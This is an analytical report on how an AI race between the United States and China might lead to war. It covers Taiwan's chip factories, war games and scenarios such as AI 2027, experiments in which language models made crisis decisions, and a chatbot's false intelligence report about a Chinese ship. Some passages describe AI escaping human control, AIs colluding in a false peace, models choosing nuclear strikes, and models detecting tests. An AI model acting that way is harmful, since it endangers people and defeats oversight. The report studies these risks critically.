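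The opposite worry is that Taiwan's chip factories make it a target. If China cannot have the chips, it might still want to deny them to the United States. Destroying the factories would be a preventive attack on the American AI industry through its suppliers rather than its data centres.

But such an attack would change the balance of computing power slowly. The destroyed factories would make no new chips, but existing chips would keep running. The United States has about five times China's computing power, according to the dataset cited earlier. Suppose China starts with 1 unit and adds half a unit a year from its own factories, while the United States stays at 5. China would need eight years to catch up. It would probably take longer, because American and Korean factories would still produce some advanced chips. A Chinese leader who thought AGI was two years away would have to fight a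 war for little gain.

Taiwan's chip factories also affect China's decision to invade only when that decision is close. Suppose Chinese leaders value control of Taiwan at 20, give an invasion a 60 percent chance of success, and expect losses of 10 apart from the chips. The invasion is then worth 12 − 10 = 2, so the prospect of losing chips worth more than 2 would deter it. If the other losses were 30, because China expected to fight the United States and perhaps risk nuclear war, China would be deterred even without the factories.

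China has claimed Taiwan since 1949, decades before anyone made an advanced chip there. American officials say that Xi Jinping has told his armed forces to be able to take the island by 2027, but that this does not mean he has decided to invade. Chips are therefore more likely to affect the timing of an invasion, or to tip a decision that is already nearly made, than to be the reason China invades.

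### How export controls change China's incentives

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so they limit what TSMC can sell to Chinese customers. The United States has since both tightened and loosened its policy. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which was about a generation behind its best.

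Controls weaken the shield, because a country already cut off from the best chips loses less if the factories are destroyed. In the example above, a strict ban might reduce China's loss from 5 to 1 and make an invasion worthwhile. China would still lose something, because its companies still buy many less advanced chips from Taiwan.

If controls work, they also put China further behind in AI, and a government that expects to fall behind has more reason to act early. Selling chips to China makes peace more valuable to it and its future look less bleak, but also shrinks the American lead. The American government therefore cannot both maximize its lead and minimize the risk of war over Taiwan.

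China has neither invaded nor blockaded Taiwan in the four years since the chip controls began, so the controls are not enough to cause a war by themselves. They have also pushed China to build up its own chip industry. If that succeeds, China will depend less on Taiwan's chips, which further weakens its reason not to attack, but it will also have less reason to resent the controls. Chip policy seems to make a Taiwan crisis somewhat more dangerous.

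### What war games of an invasion found

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published the best-known set of games in January 2023. Its researchers played out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times, setting it in 2026 and changing the assumptions between games. China won when Taiwan had to fight alone, but in most games American, Taiwanese and Japanese forces defeated the invasion and Taiwan kept its autonomy. The United States and its partners lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops, and the American losses usually included two aircraft carriers.

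The Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran 15 games to study the risk of nuclear use in a war over Taiwan. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when China's invasion was failing and the Chinese team feared that defeat would threaten the Communist Party's rule. The researchers concluded that the United States should be able to win the conventional fight but also offer China a face-saving way out. In a 2022 game run by the Center for a New American Security, the Chinese team set off a nuclear weapon near Hawaii as a warning.

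Winning the conventional battle could therefore be dangerous for everyone, including the winner. AI could increase the danger if it helped one side win quickly, because the losing government would have less time to find a way out.

All these games began with the invasion already decided, so they are useful for working out what would happen next but cannot show whether chips or AI would lead China to invade. A more recent game, CSIS's *Red Kraken*, included some of the run-up. A group of Democrats and Republicans played Washington against an AI agent that played Beijing. The crisis began in the summer of 2027, with a Chinese exercise that in effect quarantined Taiwan. American intelligence had also detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that the United States would need to mobilise. Both sides had limited resources to divide among ten targets, including ports, freight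 railways and airports.

The scenario illustrates how a war over Taiwan might reach American territory early. China would have a military reason to disrupt railways in California to delay American forces, but the American public might not see this as a limited attack.

Japan would be the country most likely to join next. In the CSIS invasion games, the United States needed its bases in Japan to win, which gave China a reason to attack them. A war involving Japan, Taiwan, the United States and China would be enormous but mostly confined to one region. It would become a world war if Russia attacked a NATO country while American forces were busy in the Pacific, or if Russia joined China directly. But after years of heavy losses in Ukraine, Russia might decide that the opportunity was not worth a war with NATO and sell China oil and weapons instead. North Korea might also attack South Korea,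 with or without Russian help.

### Attacks on data centres, and sabotage that escalates

CNAS divides the rivalry over AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. The theory of preventive war suggests that an attack on data centres is most likely in the second and third phases, when one country is about to pull ahead or already has. CNAS warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe when AGI arrives.

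CNAS also recommends that the United States hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Burdette and Demelash found that the country leading in AI may also be tempted to attack, so it makes sense for American officials to find out in advance what they would do.

Players sometimes choose to attack data centres. In one tabletop exercise about the development of very powerful AI, they used non-nuclear missiles and destroyed much of the world's computing power. This is evidence that people who have thought about AI see such an attack as a serious possibility. But a real president would have to give the order knowing that the country attacked could destroy American cities in reply.

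Where the data centres are would affect who joined the war. Article 5 of the NATO treaty treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but Article 6 limits this to Europe, North America and some nearby areas. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Virginia could therefore bring in more than 30 other countries, including nuclear-armed Britain and France, while a strike on an American base on Guam would not trigger the same obligation. Each ally would still decide for itself what help to send, but an attack on data centres in the American homeland could lead to a world war more directly than a battle around Taiwan could.

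Countries are more likely to attempt sabotage because it seems safer and because they can hope to stay hidden. But a victim that cannot identify the attacker may blame the wrong country. In Robot Insurgency, one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, players act as a committee of the president's top security advisers and respond to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls. The players concluded that working out who or what was responsible was essential to any international response.

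A misbehaving AI makes it harder to tell who is responsible for an attack. If agents built by a Chinese company attack American hospitals, the Chinese government may have ordered the attack, lost control of the agents, or had nothing to do with it because someone else was running a copy. Those possibilities call for very different responses, and a government under pressure to act within hours might choose a response before it had evidence of what had happened.

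Still, a government that suffers a cyberattack can respond in many ways short of bombing, such as sanctions or a cyberattack of its own, so the move to physical force is the least likely step on this path. Escalation would be more likely if the sabotage killed people or came during a crisis over Taiwan, when each side already expected an attack. The conflict could become a world war if the damage spread to third countries, since software that disables one company's cooling systems may also disable systems of the same make elsewhere.

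### Would fear make leaders strike first?

The last path depends on how people behave when they think their nuclear forces have been compromised. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, writes that researchers' ideas about this contradict one another. For example, connections between the two sides' networks might make both more cautious, or might lead to a nuclear war that neither intended.

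In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested some of these ideas in a game with 580 players. Each group played the leaders of a country in a crisis with another nuclear-armed state. Some groups were told that they had a cyber weapon that could get into the enemy's nuclear command system, some that their own system was vulnerable, some both, and some neither. The researchers compared the groups to see how each piece of information changed what players did.

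The researchers considered three hypotheses. Uncertainty about the technology might lead players to strike before they lost the chance, or it might make them hold back. The third hypothesis was that certainty might be the danger, because players who trusted their cyber weapon might use it as part of a larger attack on the enemy's nuclear forces.

Fear of being hacked gave players no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Schneider and colleagues were more worried about overconfidence, because groups that had a cyber weapon tended to plan more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces. They were also concerned, though less so, that some groups with vulnerable systems wanted to let commanders launch without orders from the top, or to automate the decision, so that an attack on the command system could not prevent retaliation.

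This is some of the best evidence on any of the four paths. The players' behaviour suggests that the danger comes from a confident country that believes it can disable the other side's weapons and tries to do so during a conventional war, rather than from a frightened country that launches its missiles before it loses them, as is usually assumed. AI could increase that confidence. If an AI system finds a hundred flaws in an enemy's network, a president may believe that the network can be switched off, although nobody has been able to test this.

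Rendall and colleagues warn that an opponent could manipulate a machine that made launch decisions, and that the machine might miss something a person would grasp intuitively. A country that relied on such a machine to make its deterrent more secure would accept a higher chance of an accidental launch.

The finding that fear did not push players toward nuclear use is good news, but the study is too small to rule out a serious risk of a first strike. According to the Hoover Institution, where Schneider works, she had run about one hundred games by March 2020, with players from around the world who included business and technology executives. Divided among four versions, that leaves about 25 games for each. If none of 25 groups strikes first, the true rate could still be as high as 11 percent, using the usual 95 percent confidence level, and a risk of that size would be horrifying in a real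 crisis.

In a crisis between the United States and China, an American first strike could draw in Russia. Missiles launched toward China from the central United States might pass over or near Russia, and Russian commanders would have minutes to decide where they were going. Missiles launched from submarines could take other routes. Russia might also fear that the United States, having just disarmed China, would try to disarm Russia next.

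### Intelligence Rising

The longest-running exercise about an AI race is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game created by academic researchers. The people who run it wrote up the lessons of 43 games, played over four years and lasting almost 200 hours in total. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a typical game in which four teams represent AI companies and the governments of countries such as China and the United States. Each turn, the teams divide their resources among research, safety and other aims, and move through a "technology tree" that determines which advances can follow from earlier ones.

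Across the games, companies usually ended up racing, and they often stressed safety when talking to governments but gave it low priority internally. Governments that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI, and the designers have grown more concerned about this. Serious problems, such as misinformation, tended to appear well before the most powerful AI. Games with the same starting point could end very differently.

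TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes one game, played in Paris by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. By 2027 in the game, human-level AI was within reach, and no team had spent anything on safety research that turn. One team then released a model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and killed everyone.

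The players' choices deserve more attention than the ending. Twelve informed people, free to spend their resources on safety, put them into capabilities because they distrusted one another. They fell into the prisoner's dilemma described in the theory of AI races, which shows that it can happen in practice. But the moderator decided that a chip ban made invasion more likely, so the game provides no independent evidence that it would. The extinction isn't independent evidence either, because, as TIME points out, the designers think very powerful AI will arrive soon and is likely to be dangerous, and they built this view into the rules.

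The designers accept that the game is a flawed way to predict the future. The moderator, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, told TIME that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense" of how fast things could go wrong. The 43 games are a reasonable way to give players that sense, but they are weaker as research because the published lessons come mainly from the recollections of the facilitators, who had views about AI risk before the first game. The facilitators report that governments "sometimes" resorted to force, but they don't give the number of games in which this happened.

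Officials have run similar exercises. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started a planning process for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room and played out American and Chinese moves against each other. The details are classified, so outsiders cannot compare the results with those of Intelligence Rising.

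### RAND's exercises and Breakwater

RAND has run far more games with people who work on policy. Girven reports that in one year its researchers held 52 sessions using nine different crises, for more than 1,400 player-hours. Each session lasts two hours, which implies an average of about 13 players per session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

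In most of these "Day After AGI" games, the players advise the president after some alarming event. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which China is running a crash programme to build AGI. An American company then tells the US government that it has achieved AGI and asks for direct support. The players had to judge whether the technical claims behind either programme were true. Those who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response than the others.

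As the theory predicts, the players all had the same briefing but disagreed about how far to go because they had different beliefs about what AGI would do. The players brought these beliefs with them, so the choice of whom to invite could determine what a group recommended. A committee of people from leading AI companies might well be more hawkish than one of economists who expect AI to spread slowly.

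RAND's 2026 Breakwater game is about rivalry between players who are unsure how fast AI is progressing. A game could help settle the disagreement in Kreps and colleagues over ambiguity and speed if several groups played the same crisis, some with good information about their rival and others with only rumours. Kreps would expect the groups with rumours to escalate more, but the commitment problem could lead some well-informed groups to attack.

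### AI 2027

The best-known scenario about an AI race is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, but players did not decide what happens in the published version.

In the story, an American company uses AI to speed up its own research. China is behind because it has fewer chips, so it steals one of the company's models. As the AIs improve, American officials draw up plans to attack Chinese data centres, while some Chinese officials argue for action against Taiwan. The story therefore includes several of the paths to war, but the two countries never fight a major war. In one ending, American and Chinese AIs arrange a false peace and later kill nearly everyone. In the other, the American company slows down to make its AI safer, and the two countries reach an agreement.

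The authors considered 2027 an especially likely year for the main events, but at publication at least some of them thought the events would probably happen later. Readers sometimes treated the title as a firm prediction anyway. At the end of 2025 the authors published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their previous model had. They now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding itself. In 2026 they moved their dates partway back toward the earlier ones because AI had improved faster than they expected.

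The story's path to war would be no less plausible at a later date, because the pressure for preventive war depends more on how fast AI improves once it has taken over the research than on the date.

The detail in *AI 2027* makes it persuasive. A story in which spies steal a model in a particular month, and officials then debate bombing a particular site, feels more real than the statement that espionage might raise tensions. But each added detail makes the whole story less probable, because all of the details have to come true. The scenario may be right about the general direction even if nearly every event in it turns out differently.

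### How to read the results of a game

If 4 out of 20 games about a Taiwan crisis ended with nuclear weapons being used, the 95 percent confidence interval for the probability of nuclear use would run from about 6 to 44 percent, even if the players behaved exactly as real leaders would. That probability would also apply only after such a crisis had begun, because the designers start the game with one. They have good reason to start with a serious crisis, since a game about a minor dispute that diplomats settle would teach little about nuclear war.

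Small choices in the design can also change the result. War on the Rocks describes a game between two nuclear-armed states, played by AI models, that twice ended without war. The designers then told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. A human team told to "win the AI race" has a similar incentive to press for advantage, while one told to keep its country safe might look for a deal. The length of a turn matters too, because players cannot use a hotline during a week-long crisis if each turn represents a year.

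Games are better at showing how a change in circumstances affects people's decisions. That makes the comparison between groups in Schneider and colleagues' study valuable, and researchers could do the same for AI. They could give 50 groups the same Taiwan crisis, tell half of them that the United States had cut off all chips, and see whether the Chinese teams in that half invaded more often. The moderator would have to let the players decide whether to invade. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* notes that there has been little testing of the common claim that AI makes crises less stable.

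In Tantalus, another game described by War on the Rocks, players choose an action, then see any threats that other players have made, and may change their minds before the action takes effect. Researchers can therefore count the planned attacks that players abandoned because of a threat. Historians rarely have such a record, since a government that decides not to attack has little reason to announce that it was about to.

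## Experiments that let language models decide in a crisis

Competition over AI could make war more likely by pushing armed forces to rely on AI advice before anyone knows how good it is. Commanders who want more testing may worry that the other side isn't waiting. American commanders already use AI heavily. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) notes that in the war against Iran they reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which helps identify targets, to get information in minutes that used to take hours or days. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But AI could still shape the options that reach a president.

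Researchers have studied this by letting large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make the decisions in imaginary crises.

### Eight nations run by one model

The best-known early experiment appears in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Copies of a single model ran eight invented nations, loosely based on real ones, for 14 simulated days. Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions. The 27 available actions ranged from trade talks and disarmament to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and did not mention that this was a simulation.

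The researchers ran each of five models ten times from a neutral start, ten times after an invasion and ten times after a cyberattack. The table adds up each model's results across its 30 runs.

| | Violent actions short of nuclear use | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 0 | 11.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 200 | 29 | 20.2 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 274 | 11 | 5.2 |
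| GPT-4-Base | 497 | 594 | 18.9 |

GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, so it is a poor guide to how the models that companies sell behave. The other four models took 40 nuclear actions in 120 runs. Of those four, GPT-4 and Claude 2 took none, but with only 30 runs each, they could still use nuclear weapons in almost 10 percent of simulations.

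All five models escalated at the start, and none clearly de-escalated over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's escalation score in the neutral scenario rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs, scores jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no predictable pattern.

The score can make the less dangerous model look more dangerous. It gives each action a weight, from −2 for a peaceful one to 60 for a nuclear one, and adds up the weights. GPT-4 scored twice as high as Llama-2-Chat although it was far less violent, mainly because it took about three times as many actions and many small provocations add up.

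The models also wrote down their reasons. GPT-3.5, playing a nation called Red, launched a full nuclear attack on Purple to remove Purple's new nuclear weapons and make Red dominant, which is the reasoning behind preventive war. GPT-4-Base once justified a nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it." All the models built up their nations' armed forces, even though disarming would have improved those nations' political stability. But the instructions described some nations as wanting to overturn the world order, which caused part of the rivalry.

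### A Taiwan Strait crisis with human experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The 214 human players had backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academia, and worked in 48 teams advising the American president. In the scenario, an American aircraft carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The president then uses the weapon regardless of their advice, it misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the teams recommend what to do next. Across the two moves, they could choose from 21 actions, none of them nuclear. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated 80 of these games in the main comparison.

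The more capable models resembled the experts less. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

Escalation was common among both people and models. After an aggressive first move, 94 percent of human teams were aggressive again, compared with at least 98 percent for each model. After a de-escalatory first move, 65 percent of human teams turned aggressive, compared with 73 percent for GPT-4, 85 percent for GPT-3.5 and 86 percent for GPT-4o. The gap between GPT-4 and the human experts is within the margin of error. In the first move, however, the models were more likely than people to order troops to hold fire unless fired upon.

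The models' reasoning was less human than their choices. Their simulated advisers stated an option, gave points for and against it, and hardly ever disagreed, which the researchers call a "farcical harmony". Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist, or every one as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference. The president's instructions were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Adding them made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. It may have been following the first instruction at the expense of the third.

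### Nuclear crises between newer models

Models have improved greatly since these two experiments, which are now mostly of historical interest. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as leaders of two invented nuclear powers resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population.

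In 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), at least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use. Claude did so in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. These figures may overstate actual use, because they count everything from that level upwards, including threats against cities. They may also include lesser actions that random accidents in the simulation turned into nuclear strikes. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the 95 percent figure for threats, while Payne uses it both for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for games with tactical nuclear use.

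All-out nuclear attacks were much rarer. Gemini chose one, and GPT-5.2 launched two, but both times GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, which an accident escalated to an all-out attack.

No model chose any of the eight options for withdrawing or making concessions. The mildest action they took, returning forces to their pre-crisis positions, made up 7 percent of choices. Nuclear moves led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time.

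The models explained their decisions in strategic terms. Playing a declining power, Claude wrote that accepting its losses "would trigger cascade effects globally". Gemini treated its reputation for unpredictability as a tool and threatened enemy cities. GPT-5.2 described one nuclear campaign as "strictly limited to military targets" just before an accident turned it into all-out war.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games. Without a deadline, it rarely escalated to the nuclear level and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it escalated to the nuclear level every time and won three quarters of its games. Payne attributes this to time pressure, but the games with deadlines also had more alarming instructions. In one set of instructions, both leaders read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action", so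 a model that launched was partly following its instructions.

The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a big enough lead ended the game. Mutual destruction happened only if both sides chose all-out attack in the same turn, so a model could win with a nuclear strike before its opponent could retaliate. Real nuclear powers build submarines and mobile launchers so that they can retaliate even after being struck first. Payne's games are therefore weak evidence about how these models would behave against an opponent with a secure second strike.

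The same problem affects the apparent support for the theory of preventive war. In every game about a rising and a declining power, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. But Claude's explanations show that it had been told in its instructions that the opportunity might not come again.

### The same model in three tests

Two studies from August 2026 show how much the set-up matters. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large set of nuclear policy questions. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, but threatened to use them between 8 and 22 percent of the time, depending on the model.

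*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports very different results from an experiment in which nine models advised a nuclear-armed nation whose opponent could not retaliate. The prompt presented the scenario as an academic game. GPT-5.2 launched at least 93 percent of the time, even when its side was already winning.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its answers in one study, in 64 percent of games in Payne's, and in nearly all of its answers in another. Some of this difference arises because a long game offers more chances to launch. If the chance were 2 percent a turn and each turn were independent, a 16-turn game, about Payne's average, would include a launch 28 percent of the time. The rest must come from differences in the situation, the instructions and the rules. Quoting any one of these figures as the model's willingness to use nuclear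 weapons would therefore make little sense.

Small changes to a prompt can have large effects on a model's decision. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40 percent of Touchent's English runs but never in Japanese. With the English prompt, the rate rose to 93 percent when Touchent added an instruction to write out all analysis in English, and was 37 percent when the added instruction was to reason in Japanese. Jensen and colleagues found that repeating a question could also change the answer. They put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. For 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

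A model's choices could also depend on whether it treats the crisis as real. Touchent used a board game because some models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A model that would launch a strike in a game might therefore refuse to answer when advising a real commander. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by telling their models that the consequences were real, but that may no longer work because current models can often detect when they are being tested.

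Human players in war games have also used nuclear weapons, and most of Lamparth and colleagues' experts became aggressive even after a peaceful start. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), based on survey experiments that began in 2019, concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons in war and that much depends on context and personality. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people answer the same questions as the models, so their results cannot show that replacing a human adviser with a model would make nuclear use more likely.

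### Would officers follow the advice?

In practice, a person would probably receive the model's advice and could ignore it. Kahn and colleagues tested this with 236 West Point cadets and 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received sometimes incorrect advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

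The cadets changed their answers about 40 percent less often than the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education may help people trust AI the right amount. But the cadets were also better at the task, with 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for the public, so they had less reason to change their minds.

The cadets cared little whether the advice came from an AI or a person, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested. This is sensible if the testing was good. But if a government in a hurry exaggerates how well it has tested a system, the officers who pay most attention to testing could be the ones it misleads.

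Some soldiers trust AI too little. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reprints the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to distrust its recommendations, especially when a strike could cause a lot of collateral damage, and explanations of the recommendations reduced their distrust. Distrust isn't always safer. Kahn and colleagues note that when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

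Both experiments involved identifying or striking particular targets. A president considering whether to threaten nuclear war would have more advisers but perhaps only minutes to decide, and nobody has measured how much an AI's recommendation would influence that decision.

### Advice in a crisis, and the race behind it

The strongest practical conclusion is that a single answer from a model is a poor basis for a decision in a crisis. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of seeing that recommendation at least once. Someone who already wants to make the threat could keep asking until the model recommends it, then show the president only that answer. Staff should therefore keep every answer and check whether the recommendation changes when they reword the question.

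Consistent advice can still be bad. In Jensen and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on crisis questions and also chose nuclear use most often. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that there is no method yet for verifying whether an advanced model will make catastrophically escalatory decisions in military use. Until there is one, it would be safer to have models look for overlooked facts and ways out of a crisis than to have them choose between courses of action.

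These experiments are much weaker evidence on whether an AI race causes war. The researchers supplied the crisis or the conflicting goals, and no experiment varied how hard the countries were competing over AI. A race could still add to the danger by putting unreliable AI advisers in command centres sooner. Testing this would require studying how armed forces decide that a system is ready, and whether they lower their standards when a rival seems to be ahead.

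## Real incidents and what governments have done

Armed forces already act on intelligence that AI helped produce. In spring 2026, such intelligence nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship by mistake.

### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

The United States was at war with Iran when a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme began circulating in its military. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, told the story for CNN that September, relying on four anonymous sources. According to those sources, events went as follows:

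1. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, which lists its cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying the components.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which then went around the military.
4. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship.
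5. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and learned that AI had helped to write it. They found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo and called the operation off.

CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) quotes CNN as reporting that all four sources described plans to intercept the ship, but only two said armed troops were preparing to board, and only two said aircraft were already in the air.

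Officials have neither confirmed nor denied any of this. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that the Pentagon gave CNN no comment and that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer questions. A defence official told the Daily Beast that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats on any given day and does not discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged operations (Ornedo, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, 2026). Many outlets repeated the story, but they relied on CNN, so it still depends on those four people's accounts.

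If their account is right, the operation was stopped because someone examined the evidence behind the report. Nobody had done so earlier, perhaps because the report looked normal. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that its familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. If a rule required the late check, the system worked, though only just, but if the check happened only because one officer was curious, the next false report might get through. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces have no common standard for catching them.

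The incident is also some of the best evidence that competition over AI can put unreliable systems into use too soon. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force and secure its dominance in military AI. The strategy promised to "unleash experimentation" and remove bureaucratic obstacles. Such a policy strongly encourages analysts to use chatbots. But no one has shown that the analyst in this incident would have acted differently without the policy, and intelligence agencies made serious mistakes long before they had chatbots.

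### Would boarding the ship have started a war?

One of CNN's sources said that the false report "almost started a war". Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, went further, writing that the incident could have led to human extinction. The evidence doesn't support either claim. American forces came close to boarding a merchant ship, and several more things would have had to go wrong for that to become a war. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* gives a more plausible prediction, that a boarding would have caused a serious diplomatic incident.

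A very similar incident happened in 1993, without AI. American officials insisted that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, which was stuck at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none of the chemicals. China was furious but did not use force. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA misidentified the building, and three Chinese citizens died. That did not lead to fighting between the two countries either.

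China is much stronger now, so these cases are only a rough guide. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a boarding had a 10 percent chance of killing Chinese sailors, that there was a 10 percent chance China would then retaliate with force, and that one in five such exchanges grew into a full war. The boarding would then have a 1 in 500 chance of causing a full war. That is far from "almost" causing one, but it is still a large risk to take because of a chatbot's mistake. The same mistake would be much more dangerous during a crisis over Taiwan.

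Chinese commentary was restrained. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes Shen Yi of Fudan University, who called for arrangements to stop technical failures from becoming security crises. He said the two countries could do this without sharing algorithms or military models. The newspaper had a reason to stay calm because Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington was only days away, so the article is weak evidence of how China would have reacted to armed Americans on the ship's deck.

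### Two Cold War false alarms

On November 9, 1979, computers at the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack because simulated data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighter jets and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not on board. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

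On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the Americans would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm.

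Both alarms were more dangerous than the incident with the ship, because they appeared to show a nuclear attack and left only minutes to respond. Commanders who suspect a cargo ship can usually follow it for another day. But the chatbot's error was in one respect harder to catch than the 1979 warning, which was a simple claim that other sensors could contradict. Radar can't show what is in a shipping container, and a chatbot can present a false conclusion alongside true facts, so someone has to trace each statement back to its source.

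Petrov also knew which machine had produced the warning and had reasons to distrust it, whereas the commanders in 2026 apparently did not know until the last moment that AI was involved. Labelling AI-generated analysis would be an easy improvement, although readers might soon ignore the label if it appeared on everything.

### What near misses can and cannot prove

The ship incident was a near miss, but it shows that the first steps toward a disaster can happen. A false AI-generated claim can pass through a real chain of command and put aircraft in the air, which simulated crises run by language models could not establish.

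It is much weaker evidence of how likely the remaining steps are. Suppose there have been 20 serious false alarms between nuclear powers, each with the same independent chance of leading to war, and none did. At the 95 percent confidence level, that chance could still be as high as 14 percent. It could also be one in a million. Optimists can point out that people caught the error every time, but pessimists can answer that nobody would be around to study a false alarm that had led to nuclear war.

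The record is also incomplete, because governments hide many of their mistakes and unnoticed errors are never recorded as near misses. A single incident is not enough to show that AI makes more errors than people do. That would require comparing the error rates of reports written with and without AI.

AI could increase the danger even if it were as accurate as a human analyst, because it makes reports faster to produce. Suppose analysts write 1,000 reports a year that could prompt military action, 1 percent are badly wrong, and reviewers catch 95 percent of those. On average, one bad report gets through every two years. If AI triples the number of reports and the busier reviewers catch only 90 percent of the bad ones, three get through every year.

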